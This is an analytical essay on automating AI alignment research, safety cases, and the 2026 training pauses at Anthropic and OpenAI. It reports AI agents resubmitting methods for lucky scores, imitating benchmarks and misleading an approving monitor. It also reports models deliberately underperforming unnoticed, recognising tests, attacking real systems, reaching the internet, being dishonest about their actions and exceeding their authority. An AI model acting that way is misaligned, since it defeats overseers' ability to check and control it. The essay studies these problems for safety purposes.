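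The score came from three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which penalises a method that does well on some benchmarks and badly on others. If a method closed 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 55% and the geometric mean about 32%. They also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

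Anthropic reports that the agents found methods that worked for each of the ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top method for each failure also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The researchers then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models nearly always did better than the untrained ones.

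This is good evidence that the agents improved the models' behaviour rather than just learning to pass particular tests. The variety of tests seems to have been essential, since methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. But a model 4.7 times the size of a very small one is still small, so these transfers provide little evidence about frontier models.

#### The comparison with human researchers

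For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a method, which the team implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they could not improve them. The agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts per failure, and picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the result. If every method were equally good and the scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would be about one above it.

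How far the agents outperformed human researchers also depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues see this as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the tests, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour, so this arrangement could be useful even if the best people still have better ideas.

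Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference in 30 runs compared with 30 without one. But all the agents had read the literature, so this doesn't show that they could do without human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used variants of one published technique. When the researchers removed the literature survey in a single test run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. There might be no literature to survey for a new kind of failure.

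#### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the experiment closest to the plan, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on simulated audits of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

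Sonnet 5's solution used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because production training has to fix far more than ten failures. Sonnet 5 also developed its solution using the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

A model can match the released model on these audits and still be unsafe. When Anthropic later recreated the cybersecurity incidents, the released Opus 4.8 took severely harmful actions in 39% of runs. There is little reason to expect that a solution developed against the ten measured failures would also prevent these actions. The experiment does show that a weaker model can improve a stronger one on known problems, at least when the difference in capability is small.

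#### Cheating and the limits of the study

Chen and colleagues found suspected cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, an agent created training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approved its methods. Some transcripts fell into more than one group. None of the 39 methods became a reported result, and only one, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three for the failure it targeted.

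The low rate is encouraging after the previous study, and the new design probably helped, since agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. But Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the methods and searched the transcripts for cheating, so any blind spot it has may affect all three tasks. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. It warns that future models may not do this.

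The study also covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. Anthropic's blog post about the work is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the full paper's title more accurately limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which production models normally undergo. Their methods may also have damaged abilities they did not measure.

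They are concerned that alignment research may become slower than capabilities research as models improve. The agents could try so many methods because each test took about half an hour. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each test took three days, five agents would need at least 90 days for 150 attempts. A developer whose models improved at twice the old rate might have to start the next generation before the search finished.

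### Research questions without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when nobody gave it a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so agents could not look up the answers. An agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

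One question, close to alignment, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when the data a model encounters differs from its training data. The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

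Both papers clearly failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too soon and settled for weaker questions. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five.

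AI reviewers pointed out many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Identifying a paper's flaws was therefore not enough to produce good research. It is also unclear how well the AI reviewers could tell good research from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

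After a few methods failed, the agent working on data detection argued that no method of that kind could work. This mistake would be especially dangerous in safety research. An agent checking a model for deception could run a few weak tests, find nothing and conclude that the model was not deceptive. Even an honest agent could do this. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents openly reported results that made their papers less impressive.

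Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. The research team also acknowledges that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced many of the same problems, so they were probably not specific to Claude. More capable models may overcome them, and the team plans to test some. But the model alone can't easily explain why Anthropic's results were different, since both studies used Opus 4.8. The most likely explanation is that the agents in Anthropic's study had a score, which they could use to see when an approach was failing and whether a new one was better.

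### The "automation collapse" objection

A score also leaves a problem that better agents would not solve. Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton describe it in *Automation collapse*, where they distinguish ways of automating safety research by what people understand and check:

| Who develops the method | What people rely on |
|---|---|
| People, with AI filling in details | Their understanding of the method |
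| AI, with people checking experimental results | The experiments |
| AI, with people also checking its reasoning | The experiments and their understanding of AI-written arguments |
| AI alone | The AI's own judgement |

Suppose an AI invents a training method nobody understands, and people accept it because the trained model passes their tests. Their confidence then depends entirely on the claim that the tests would have caught an unsafe model. To defend that claim, they need an argument about the whole process, including the AI that searches for methods, the environment it works in and the tests. Because people designed that process, it is in effect a human-written safety method with AI filling in the details, and it faces the same obstacles as any other. For example, a model might recognise the tests or exploit mistakes that human judges consistently make.

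Experimental results alone are not enough to show that a method produces safe models. Suppose a test passes every safe model and 1% of unsafe ones. If researchers have good reasons to give a method a 50% chance of working, a pass raises that to about 99%. Now suppose an AI tries 1,000 methods and only ten of them produce safe models. All ten pass, but so do about ten of the other 990, so a method that passes has only about a 50% chance of being safe. The test is the same in both cases, but researchers had more reason to expect the first method to work before they ran it.

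People can supply that reason by checking the AI's explanation of why its method should work. This avoids the collapse but shifts work to human reviewers, who already have less and less time to review each day of agent work. The short papers in Anthropic's study are a start, because they show what each method does and why the agent expected it to work. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying their agents' ideas took much less time than inventing them would have. They expect this checking to become harder if developers reward AI only for results, and suggest also training it to produce work that people can follow.

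Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI mistakes are likely to be harder to catch than human ones. Training rewards a model for work that looks right to human judges, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones judges miss. Models also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

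Studies by copies of one model may share mistakes, just as AI reviewers can. If many studies all rest on the same false assumption, together they could make a developer much more confident than it should be.

Despite this objection, Irving, Korbak and Hilton accept that a process designed by people and run by AI could speed up progress considerably. They ask developers to examine it as critically as any other safety method, and to check whether a simpler process with less automation would be enough. A simpler process would be easier to analyse and contain, and might work with weaker, less dangerous models.

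### The case for starting early

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (April 2025) that developers will have to automate some safety work, whatever problems that brings. Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, AI will speed up capabilities work, and people will struggle to make superhuman systems safe without AI's help. He therefore wants developers to start immediately with the parts current models can do.

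Hobbhahn distinguished automating a procedure that people have designed from automating the research itself. Models can already write test scenarios, attack other models to find weaknesses, and label the features identified with interpretability tools. He was much more doubtful that 2025 models could produce useful new ideas, but thought people could prepare for models that would.

He suggests that researchers write detailed project proposals that a later model could carry out, and develop measures of success that are hard to cheat. They would also build procedures that a developer could use with each new model on the day it is ready. For instance, before using a new model to monitor others, the developer would already have tests for whether it underperforms on purpose or would collude with the models it watches. The order of this work matters because a test for misalignment is less useful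 if the developer cannot yet tell when a model recognises that it is being tested.

He also rejects the simplest version of the plan, which is to build a human-level AI and tell it to solve alignment. The instruction is too vague, the developer would have no good reason to trust the AI, and people who had not thought hard about how to judge proposed solutions could not tell a good one from a bad one.

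Hobbhahn makes a convincing case for starting early, but the need for automation does not show that it will work. His argument answers the collapse objection only for procedures that people design and understand, which Irving, Korbak and Hilton do not oppose automating. For AI-written research, he also relies on people's ability to evaluate it. Starting early helps most if developers spend the time on evaluation, because if they mainly produce more methods, they will have more results to judge without a better way to judge them.

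Wen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their experiment. They think the main constraint on alignment research is moving from inventing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. If so, agents could free safety staff from the work they do now, but staff would still have to do the part that is hardest to check.

### What would show that the gains carry over

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to get reliable work from AI agents on tasks that people cannot check. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on good behaviour carrying over, which depends on predicting how a model will generalise. They could also use scalable oversight, for example by breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check. This can fail when the smaller judgements are all correct but share an assumption that makes the combined conclusion wrong.

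Researchers could test whether success on scored tasks predicts success on unscored ones by hiding the score from agents. They would choose a problem that has a reliable measure, withhold that measure, and ask the agents to pick the best method and say how confident they are. They would then compare the agents' choices with the true scores. If agents that see their scores do well and agents that don't see them do badly, success on scored tasks is a poor guide to success on unscored ones. Anthropic has done part of this with hidden benchmarks, but its agents still had visible scores to guide them.

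A test closer to the real decision would use models whose flaws the researchers already know. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. Agents would investigate a mixture of these and normal models and report which they considered safe. If the agents flagged all 56, the researchers could be about 94% confident that the agents miss fewer than one in twenty models of that kind (1 − 0.95⁵⁶). Flagging all 56 would show nothing if the agents flagged the normal models too. The result would apply only to flaws similar to the implanted ones, and natural misalignment may be harder to find.

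Experiments like those of Kirgis and colleagues could cover research that has no score. A larger version would use many unpublished alignment questions and mix good and bad human papers with the agents' work. Experts would grade all the papers without knowing who wrote them, which would remove an obvious source of bias. Including good and bad human papers would show whether AI reviewers can tell them apart.

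Developers could also ask agents to predict failures. Chen and colleagues propose training a model on the history of earlier generations to forecast which new or rare failures will appear in the next. A series of correct forecasts would be strong evidence that AI can recognise problems that have no benchmark yet.

These tests would have to include deliberately bad research, because a capable model might do well when it predicts that people will check its work and worse when it doesn't. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that models could deliberately underperform in machine-learning experiments and research decisions without simple AI monitors noticing. All the tests also require people to establish the right answer in some other way. People can still do this for much of today's research, so developers would have to run the tests before AI moves on to questions that people cannot answer independently.

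## What a safety argument must show, and what happens if it cannot be made

A developer has to decide whether alignment tests, monitoring records and security reviews together show that a model is safe enough to use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI developers could do the same.

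In a safety case, the developer has to argue convincingly that a system is safe, and until then the system is assumed to be unsafe. The case includes an objective that defines what counts as safe enough, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold, such as who can use the model and with which safeguards. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and the people deciding whether to use the system read the result. A list of passed tests is not enough, because the developer must also explain why passing them makes a catastrophe unlikely.

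As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Nobody could show that a system is below that threshold just by watching it, because even with no catastrophes, it would take about 30 million years of use to be 95% confident. The developer has to infer the risk of an event that has never happened from things it can measure, such as how often a model tries to leave its sandbox.

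### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer might worry that a research agent preparing training data for its successor will plant a hidden flaw in the data. The developer could argue that the agent lacks the skill to design a flaw that would survive training, that reviewers and monitors would catch the flaw before training began, or that the agent has no inclination to plant one.

The argument from inability is the easiest to support because a developer can test what a model can do, and the argument holds regardless of the model's goals. But it expires as the tools and instructions around the model improve. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for the improvement expected in one year, after which the developer has to write a new safety case. If improvement is twice as fast as expected, the developer needs a new case after six months.

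Safeguards can still support a safety argument once a model is capable of causing harm, but only while they keep up with the model. If a system could defeat every safeguard, the only argument that could still hold is that it would not try to cause harm. That argument is also the hardest to support, because a misaligned model trying to pass the tests would behave well in them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

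### The misalignment argument in Anthropic's August Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report uses all three kinds of argument in its chapter on catastrophic harm from misaligned models. The main argument covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic divides it into eight claims and distinguishes misalignment that staff already know about from misalignment they may have missed. Missed misalignment could be pervasive, affecting a model's behaviour in general, or context-dependent, appearing only in some situations.

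The table paraphrases the claims and works out what would happen to each if AI did all the research.

| Claim about the models of July 2026 | Kind of argument | Under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | Inability | Lapses, since the system could do the work of the people who build the monitoring |
| Known misalignment would cause little harm | Would not try | Weakens, because the same fault does more harm with more access |
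| Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | Would not try | Holds only if people can trust the evidence |
| Severe misalignment limited to some contexts would cause little harm | Would not try | Weakens, because research creates new situations |
| Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safeguards | Depends on monitors and records that the system cannot alter |
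| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed pervasive misalignment | Safeguards | Weakens, because AI reviewers may share the fault |
| Anthropic has considered the threats well enough | Completeness | Weakens, because threats change faster |
| Deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk | Security | Weakens unless security improves, since research agents can alter training |

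The first argument to fail would be that the model is too incapable to be dangerous. A system that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers would understand how the company trains, tests and monitors its models. It might still be bad at deception, but Anthropic could no longer infer that from a general lack of skill. Even for the July models, Anthropic warns that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

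If a safety argument cannot rely on the models being unable to cause harm, it depends much more on the claim that nobody has overlooked severe, pervasive misalignment. Anthropic supports this claim in four ways: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, its examination of how it trained these models, and the alignment assessment. None of these alone is enough to conclude that such misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic thinks two of them make it only "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining all four.

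How strong four kinds of evidence are together depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose people start out thinking that hidden misalignment is as likely as not, and suppose each kind of evidence looks reassuring for every aligned model and for one misaligned model in four. If the four fail independently, they all look reassuring for only one misaligned model in 256, so four reassuring results lower the chance of misalignment to about 0.4%. If a single fault makes all four fail together, they are worth no more than one piece of evidence, and the chance falls only to 20%.

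Full automation would push Anthropic towards the second figure. The same family of models could design the training, run the experiments with adversarial training and do the assessment, so one unnoticed fault might make all the evidence look good. Anthropic already includes a review by Claude in the chapter. This does little damage while people can follow and check the argument themselves, but Claude's review would be a poor substitute for theirs if they couldn't.

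The safeguards would have to make up the difference, and they are weakest against the worst case. As an invented example, if there were a 1% chance of unnoticed pervasive misalignment and a 60% chance that safeguards would stop the resulting catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe would be 0.4%. If automation made people unsure enough to raise the first figure to 10% and cut the second to 20%, the risk would be 8%, twenty times as high.

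#### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic practised making this kind of argument in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from that summer's models to be very low but not fully negligible. In an April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic again called the risk "very low" but considered it higher than for earlier models, and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

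The August report raised the rating to "low". In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during its cybersecurity tests. Those incidents mainly weaken the claim that a model would not try, because pre-release tests had not predicted them.

The new rating is probably a fair response, and it shows that a written argument can lead a company to admit that one of the argument's premises has weakened. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the Risk Reports but came to approve of them because Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he makes that approval conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

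*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's external review of the chapter. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A review on these terms can find bad reasoning, but it can't establish whether the test results and monitoring records behind the reasoning are genuine, which would matter most once AI had produced them.

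### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In other industries, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Published work on AI safety cases is mostly about whether a finished model is safe to release.

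They compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test engines, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but an engine is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its development. An AI developer that tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong has only the last part of the safety argument.

Feakins and colleagues also find gaps within the arguments. One published framework cites evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but omits the reasoning that should connect the two. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They also discuss a related worry from the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence and that arguing for safety has a bad effect on how they think.

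This last problem is serious for a company that has already announced a release date. An outside reviewer with the power to refuse approval would help. But Buhl and colleagues concede there is little evidence that safety cases work, even in established industries. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but accidents are so rare that it is very hard to measure whether that view is right.

The comparison with engines also has a limit. Engineers know what each part of an engine is for, whereas AI is "grown more than designed", as OpenAI's chief scientist puts it in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He calls the company's large training runs experiments, whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. Careful decisions during development are therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an engine, and developers will have to rely more on tests than an aviation engineer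 would like.

Feakins and colleagues' criticism about timing can be taken further for automated research. A research model's flaws can persist in its successors, so a safety case that ended when the model was retired would end too early. The developer would have to keep track of what the model produced and, if it found a flaw, reopen the safety case for later models.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

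On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which moves part of the argument to an earlier stage. It covers reinforcement learning, where the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents had shown how much could go wrong before release. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* sorts the recommendations under alignment training, containment and monitoring:

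- Use AI agents and people to remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that try to exploit their environment.
- Track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further work.
- Keep a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from the automated graders, so that training does not teach it to disguise that reasoning.
- Let copies of the model attack the sandbox and every service it could reach, and close the gaps they find.
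- Store agents' records where nobody can alter them afterwards, and automatically pause a run after a high-priority alert.

This list of practices is not a safety case as Buhl and colleagues define it, because it does not explain why following the practices makes the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI seems to recognise the difference. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can become as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

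Two of the practices would be especially useful for automated research. Unalterable records would give investigators some evidence that was safe from editing by the models under suspicion. With a fixed limit on test recognition, a developer would know in advance how much recognition would disqualify its alignment results. Models may recognise a test without writing that they have, so the limit is imperfect, but it is still better than deciding how much recognition is too much after a model is finished.

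The September guidelines do not cover a model's use inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review at each stage, from research to internal deployment to external deployment. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. As a model gains access to more systems in deployment, alignment matters more, and so do the controls built into those systems.

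That order makes sense for a product, but it is less reassuring for a research agent, which needs broad access to do its job. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. An AI that does all the research would need much of this access, so OpenAI would be relying heavily on alignment where a failure could do the most damage.

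In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz does not know whether the September proposal would be enough, but thinks fully implementing it would put developers far ahead of where they are now. Feakins and colleagues would probably still object to a separate case for reinforcement learning, because they argue that splitting a model's development into parts misses how decisions in one part affect the others.

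### When no adequate argument exists

A safety case is useful only if the developer acts differently when it can't make one. Anthropic once promised to pause if it couldn't make one, but under its present policy, whether it must delay depends on competitors. In that policy, a "highly capable" model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its automated-research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to do |
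|---|---|
| It has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' protection, delaying if necessary |
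| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close behind and cannot show that its model is safe | No commitment to delay |

The last row is inferred from what the other rows leave out, and it probably describes the situation Anthropic will face. OpenAI is also trying to automate research and was never far behind in 2026. Under the second row, Anthropic must delay only if *all* the relevant competitors can make a strong argument. One careless competitor therefore releases Anthropic from the commitment, even though a careful developer's decision might matter most in that case.

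Even a lead would give Anthropic only limited time to solve the safety problem. Suppose Anthropic were ahead by an amount of progress that used to take a year, and a competitor were advancing at twice the old rate. If Anthropic stopped completely, the lead would be gone in six months. At five times the old rate, it would be gone in about ten weeks. Once the lead was gone, the commitment would lapse whether or not the problem was solved.

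Anthropic added in April that it would "strongly consider" pausing in the uncovered case. If it continued instead, it could defend the decision with a marginal risk analysis, arguing that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create. It would then have to describe the competition and what it had done to warn the public. If that analysis played a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the Risk Report.

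Those are real hurdles, but the question is now whether the model is much worse than what everyone else is doing, rather than whether it is safe. A model can be very unsafe and still pass that test.

#### Would a lone pause help?

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. This argument is strongest when one of them is close behind the developer that pauses and would act the same whatever others did.

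Any developer can argue that it should stop only if its competitors do. If three companies all take this position, none stops, even if each would prefer that all three did. A binding promise by one of them could make it easier for the others to follow, and Anthropic gave up the chance to test this before the situation arose.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the revision broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. He also argues that nothing in the new policy is likely to bind the company, which can change it at any time, so readers have to trust Anthropic to do what it thinks is right. He cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does not meet the standards it recommends to everyone, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

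That test seems fair, because the case for a conditional promise depends on the company being unable to commit to more, which isn't true of a company in the lead. Anthropic would reply that it has no clear lead. Outsiders cannot easily check this, since they would have to know what its competitors have built but not released.

### What stopped work in 2026, and what let it restart

The two companies did stop some of their work during 2026, and OpenAI's stops were the more frequent.

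| What stopped | Trigger | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of an OpenAI model built for long tasks, by July | It got around its restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not covered | New tests, further alignment work, monitoring of whole sessions |
| Two weeks of reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models for release, by August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical cyber abilities | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
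| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, from August | The same | Evidence of alignment and working safeguards from smaller runs |
| Training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | Tighter security and no live internet access in frontier training |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | It was more deceptive than Astra and exceeded its authority | None announced, but OpenAI hopes to retrain from the same base model |
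| Initial training of Anthropic's next model, November to at least January | Alignment and security below the standard that Anthropic thinks the model needs | Enough progress on safety |

Most of OpenAI's stops followed an incident, but the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after staff found problems in tests before release, which is how the process should work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business because users would not have liked the model. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

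OpenAI's written thresholds explain only part of this record. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release when a model reaches the High level of a capability, and also during development when it reaches Critical. Astra's possible Critical rating in cybersecurity therefore called for action. But the framework tracks capabilities, not tendencies such as deception and exceeding authority. It treated sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for further research. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Sam Altman gave a different reason for the August slowdown, saying that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

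A total stop was also rarely necessary. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Much of the work on Astra stayed paused for longer, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. This is a good model for later pauses because it slows the dangerous work while some of the research needed to end the pause continues.

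Most restarts depended on better containment and monitoring. The September stop lasted 11 days, long enough to close a gap in a network but far too short to find out why a model had gone through it. OpenAI judged for itself that restarting was safe. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

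For the largest training run, OpenAI wanted evidence of aligned behaviour from smaller runs, a condition closer to a safety argument. Such evidence is useful if models change gradually, but it would miss a tendency that appeared only at full scale. Anthropic lists this among the dangers in its own argument.

OpenAI's "Control Room" can now cut off further model outputs within 35 seconds of an order, according to ITHome. Deciding when to give that order and when to withdraw it takes longer. In 2026, staff mostly knew what they had to repair. But if a developer stopped because it could not show that an automated research system was aligned, nobody would know what repair would be enough, so the pause would have no clear end. Commercial pressure to restart would grow every week, and there would be no agreed standard for deciding whether to do so.

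The 2026 pauses weaken the strongest version of Anthropic's argument against stopping alone. OpenAI paused without waiting for its competitors and remained one of the leading developers. But it paused only part of its work, for days or weeks. A year-long pause while competitors ran automated research would be a very different test.

### How fast development should go

Pachocki warned in September that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, although he directs research at OpenAI, which is trying to build an automated researcher. He says OpenAI focuses on automation because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he does not think greatly accelerating this research is the right choice for the field as a whole.

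He wants people to stay involved in improving AI while alignment and monitoring get stronger, and he wants developers to slow down together where confidence in those measures is too low. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will be common until there are shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. The weakness of this plan is that, until those standards exist, each company decides for itself how much confidence is enough.

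Amodei would give that decision to regulators, who under his November outline could block a new frontier model's training or internal use. The developer would have to make its argument before the model existed, which is much closer to what Feakins and colleagues want. The developer would then have to predict the model's behaviour from earlier models, so this would work best if each generation differed only moderately from the last. Amodei's proposed speed limits would help with that.

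A September 2026 paper by Chan, Hinton and others makes a more modest request. According to Mowshowitz, the paper, which has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warns that automated AI research may be imminent and could cause people to lose control of the future, and calls on the government to find out quickly what is happening. Governments could do this without agreeing to any slowdown, and they would need the information anyway to judge whether a company's safety argument was true.

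Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and the US administration see no need for an industry-wide slowdown. Pachocki makes the best argument for their side, which is that defenders need much smarter models soon to secure critical computer systems and stop rogue agents that other people build. He also points out that important advances in alignment came from general AI progress. For example, reading a model's chain of thought became possible only once models reasoned in words. A long pause could delay more advances of this kind, along with new dangers.

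He still rejects racing ahead whatever the risk, and the argument for defence does not require it. A developer can use the models it already has to repair vulnerable systems while holding back the next one. Defence justifies a faster pace only if the new model helps defenders more than it adds to the danger, and a developer that cannot show its own model is safe has little basis for claiming this.

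People who want a slower pace agree that someone other than the developer should judge the safety argument, but have not settled who. In its policy, Anthropic favours having third parties decide both which developers must make such an argument and whether it is good enough. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could end the practice of each company writing its own standard and assessing its own work. But it would still be an industry body, and its first hard decision would be whether to tell one of its founding companies to stop.
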